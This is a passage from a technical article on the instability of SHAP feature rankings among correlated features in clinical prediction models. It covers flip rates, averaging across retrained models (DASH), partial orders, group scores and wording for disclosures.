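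A high *Z* does show which feature would have the higher average score over a very large number of retrained models. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, enough tosses will prove that it favours heads, but the next toss still has a 40% chance of being tails. By this test, even worst perimeter and worst area, with a gap ratio of about 0.15, would probably count as "stable" after about 170 models, although nearly half of those models would rank them in the opposite order.

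With only five models, 1.96 is also too low a threshold for that more modest claim. The standard deviation is itself a rough estimate, and the usual correction (Student's *t*) raises the threshold to 2.78. Without it, about 12% of pairs with no real difference would be counted as different, instead of 5%. A low *Z* from five models doesn't prove a tie, because a real difference can easily go undetected.

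Readers can estimate the flip rate by counting how often the order changes across retrained models. If five models all give the same order, the true flip rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit falls to about 11% if 25 models all agree, and to just under 5% if 59 do.

The models also have to differ. The paper's sample code changes only the seed and leaves XGBoost's other settings at their defaults. The paper says XGBoost samples 80% of the rows by default, but the default is to use every row and every column. All 25 models would therefore be identical, the standard deviation across them would be zero, and the code would report no unstable pairs.

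### Averaging over 25 or 50 models

Step 4 averages the SHAP scores of the retrained models. Caraker and colleagues call this averaging *DASH*, short for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. If the models are independent, averaging over *M* of them divides the standard deviation of a score by √*M*. Two analysts who each average 25 models should therefore agree on how the features rank more often than two who each train one.

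For the hardest breast cancer pair, worst perimeter and worst area, this took many models. The table compares the paper's measurements with what its formula predicts for a gap ratio of 0.15:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured flip rate | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |
| Predicted flip rate | 44% | 37% | 32% | 23% | 14% |

The sudden drop to zero at 50 is almost certainly an artefact, because all the averages came from the same 50 trained models. The paper doesn't explain how the smaller groups were drawn, but if no model can appear twice in a group, only one group of 50 is possible. Every repetition then gives the same average, so the disagreement is zero. Groups of 25 drawn this way also share about half their models, so 29.8% may understate the disagreement between two teams that each train their own. A fair test would be to train several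 separate sets of 50 models and compare their averages.

The paper's formula for the number of models confirms that 50 isn't enough. To keep the chance of a reversed average below δ, an analyst needs

$$M \ge \left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\text{gap ratio}}\right)^2$$

For a 5% chance, the numerator is 1.645, so *M* is 2.71 divided by the square of the gap ratio:

| Gap ratio | Flip rate of single models | Models for a 5% flip rate | Models for 1% |
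|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 11 | 22 |
| 0.33 | 37% | 25 | 50 |
| 0.15 | 44% | about 120 | about 240 |
| 0.05 | 48% | about 1,080 | about 2,160 |

The recommended 25 models are enough for a 5% flip rate only if the average gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. Caraker and colleagues calculate that perimeter and area need 120 models to reach that rate. This contradicts a flip rate of zero at 50 models, although they call the two consistent.

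The gap ratio in this formula usually comes from a small pilot, which makes the result very uncertain. For job and telephone, the five pilot models give a ratio of 0.29, which means about 33 models are needed. But a ratio estimated from five models can easily be wrong by 0.4 or more, so the number needed could be anywhere from three to thousands.

If two features are exactly equal in importance, averaging over more models will never settle their order. Their averages get closer, but one is nearly always slightly ahead, and which one is a matter of chance. The paper proves that the averages tie exactly if each feature dominates in the same number of models, which can't happen for a pair with 25 models because 25 is odd. Software that sorts the averages will still print a ranking without ties, so reporting ties requires a separate rule, such as treating two features as tied if more than 5%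 of the models reverse their order.

A comparison on synthetic data suggests how much such a rule can add. The features came in correlated groups of five, and the table shows how often pairs within a group changed order:

| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| No ranking where confidence intervals overlap | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |

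The method in the last row left about 45% of the pairs unranked, so its low flip rates apply only to the easier pairs it did rank. This is a reasonable trade-off for readers who prefer no ranking to a wrong one.

### Stability gains on real data

The companion paper by Caraker and colleagues tests a more elaborate version of DASH. It trains 200 XGBoost models with varied settings, keeps those that predict nearly as well as the best, selects up to 30 that use the features most differently, and averages their SHAP scores. The paper compares this with the best of 30 tuned models and with a plain average over 30 models that differ only in their seeds. Stability is again the average rank correlation between repetitions:

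| Data set | Best single model | Average over seeds | Full DASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.376 | 0.862 | 0.925 |
| Superconductors | 0.840 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| California house prices | 0.969 | 0.977 | 0.978 |

Averaging clearly helps where features are highly correlated, and most of the gain comes from averaging alone. On the superconductor data, averaging the best-scoring models without selecting for variety did better than full DASH, at 0.976. On the house-price data, the gain over a single model was too small to distinguish from chance.

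These repetitions all used the same division of the data, so they don't capture the instability that comes from having different patients. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, the researchers combined seven data samples with seven model seeds. Averaging reduced the variation due to the choice of model by 86% but the variation due to the data by only 31%, and the data accounted for 74% of the variation that remained. Two hospitals that each average 30 models can therefore still get different rankings because their patients differ.

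The companion paper also proposes a *Feature Stability Index*, which divides the variation in a feature's SHAP scores across models by its average importance. Features with high importance and a low index count as "robust drivers" whose rankings are trustworthy. On the breast cancer data, these include worst perimeter and worst area. Both are reliably important, but their order relative to each other is close to random, so an index for single features can't replace checking whether the order of each pair is stable.

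Averaging can also produce a stable explanation that is less accurate than a single model's when only one of two correlated features affects the outcome. In a simulation of this case with a correlation of 0.9, the irrelevant feature received 6.8% of the credit in the best single model, 7.4% in the plain average, and 8.9% in full DASH. At a correlation of 0.95, it received 17.3% in full DASH.

### An average doesn't describe the model in use

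As with refusal letters, the main objection is that an averaged explanation can name a feature the model in use barely relies on. If a hospital's model relies almost entirely on perimeter but the average gives area equal credit, a doctor could wrongly think an error in the area measurement would change her patient's result.

Caraker and colleagues reply that DASH is meant to explain what a class of models learns from the data. For someone debugging a particular model, they recommend using both the average and that model's own SHAP scores, with a warning about the instability of those scores. The companion paper compares DASH to a stress test that the hospital or bank runs in the background, and advises keeping a record of both rankings.

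This reply is convincing for research papers, but it doesn't justify showing the average to a doctor or an applicant as the reason for a prediction. The paper doesn't keep these two uses separate when it recommends the averaged ranking for customer-facing decisions and describes DASH as a way to explain complex models faithfully.

A hospital can avoid the conflict by using the average of the 25 models to make its predictions. SHAP scores for an averaged prediction are exactly the averages of the individual models' scores if all the models use the same background data and output scale. The analyst must average the scores with their plus and minus signs. If a feature adds 4 points in one model and subtracts 4 in another, it has no effect on the average of their predictions, but averaging only the sizes would give it a score of 4. The main paper averages the sizes, while the companion paper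 keeps the signs. The combined model would need its own validation, which is a serious obstacle for a product that a regulator has already authorised.

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, argue against combining models because the individual models use the features differently. In their example, neural networks predicted heart disease from six features in the Framingham study of 4,434 people. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure were the top two features in one network and at or near the bottom in others.

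They propose training one stabilised network instead. They first train 200 networks on random resamples of the patients, then train a final one with a penalty for predictions that differ from those of the 200. In data on 40,830 heart attack patients, the final network's predictions differed from the median of the 200 by 0.019 on average, compared with 0.059 for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was about the same.

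A doctor could then get an explanation of the same single model that made the prediction. But Matijevic and Yau didn't test whether a second stabilised network, trained on new patients, would rank the features the same way. Two networks can predict the same risk for every patient while one relies on systolic pressure and the other on diastolic. Matijevic and Yau's objection to combined models is also weaker than it sounds, because a combined model has its own SHAP scores, however much its members differ.

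### Group scores, partial orders and simpler models

A *group score* treats correlated features as one, so they don't have to be ranked against each other. In the example with body weight in kilograms and pounds, credit moved between the two features, but their total was always 10 points. Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting the group's total and its share of all the credit, and noting that the order within the group is unstable.

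The analyst should add up the signed scores for each patient before averaging over patients. If systolic pressure adds 8 points and diastolic pressure subtracts 6, blood pressure as a whole adds 2, not 14. She also has to decide which features to group, and correlation is a poor guide. Mean area and mean concave points are correlated, for example, but grouping them would hide an order that held in 49 of 50 models. Grouping works better for features that measure the same thing and actually swap ranks. Even then, a group of ten features may rank first only because of its size.

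Another option is a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. Caraker and colleagues cite 2023 work by Laberge and colleagues, who looked for consensus across sets of good models and observed that feature rankings are inherently partial. In the strictest version, the analyst ranks one feature above another only if every good model does.

A partial order can express results that a list with ties can't. Suppose lactate ranks above age in 30 of 50 models, age ranks above platelets in 32, and lactate ranks above platelets in all 50. Lactate and age are tied, and so are age and platelets, but lactate is clearly ahead of platelets. A list would have to either tie all three or give age an unsupported rank.

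However, requiring every model to agree is too strict for most purposes. The one model in 50 that reversed mean area and mean concave points would remove that result, and training more models can only remove more results. The results that remain also depend on how much worse than the best model another model can be and still count as good. A rule such as "at least 95% of 100 retrained models agree" is more practical, as long as the report states both numbers.

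A simpler model, such as a linear or logistic regression with a few features, has the advantage that its weights are the model. Ordinary regression also gives the same weights for the same data, whatever the random seed. But collinearity still makes the difference between two correlated features' weights vary more from one dataset to another. At a correlation of 0.98, a hospital needs 50 times as many patients to compare the two weights as precisely as it could with uncorrelated features. A regression on perimeter and area could easily give perimeter the larger weight at one hospital and area at another.

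The hospital can also drop one of the two features before training. That removes the competition between them, but it changes the predictions and may discard useful information. It also doesn't show that the remaining feature is better. But if a new clinical model is just as accurate without area, leaving it out is probably the simplest solution.

For a published ranking, a partial order based on retrained models is the most informative of these options, but group scores are easier to read. For a model already in use, the analyst should explain that model and report the retraining results separately.

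### Wording for a disclosure

Caraker and colleagues offer a standard text for reports that contain SHAP rankings. It lists the correlated features, the threshold used to group them, and an estimated flip rate, and states that the features' order changes with the training seed. It also states that readers should treat these features as interchangeable contributors, and that the ranking between groups is stable because *Z* is above 1.96.

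That last assurance should be removed, because *Z* above 1.96 doesn't show that single models agree. The word "interchangeable" is also risky in a hospital, where a reader might conclude that one test can replace another. The text for group scores goes further and says that any member of the group may be chosen for the model without affecting its quality. Two features swapping ranks doesn't prove this, since the model may need both. To test it, the analyst would have to remove one and measure the model's accuracy.

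A disclosure should also include exactly what changed between models. In another simulation in the paper, with a correlation of 0.9, 12 of 20 pairs were unstable with complete data. When the researchers deleted 10% of the values at random, all 20 pairs were unstable. A flip rate measured on complete data, with only the seed changed, may be far lower than the rate on real hospital records.

For a sepsis model, a clinical version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

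> **Systolic and mean blood pressure are tied.** We trained this type of model 100 times, each time with a new random seed and a new random sample of patients from our three hospitals. We left missing test results as they appear in the records. Systolic pressure ranked higher in 56 models and mean pressure in 44, a flip rate of 44%, so their order is not a reason to measure or treat one rather than the other. Two results remain reliable: lactate ranked above both in 98 of the 100 models, and blood pressure as a whole, with the two scores added for each patient, ranked second in 95. These rankings describe how the models make predictions, not what causes death in sepsis. We have not tested the models on patients from other hospitals.

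This text belongs in the research paper or the user manual, next to the ranking for the whole group of patients. On the doctor's screen, ties should instead be determined by tests like those proposed for the ImmunoScore, which need no retraining. The screen could show tied blood pressures as a single bar.
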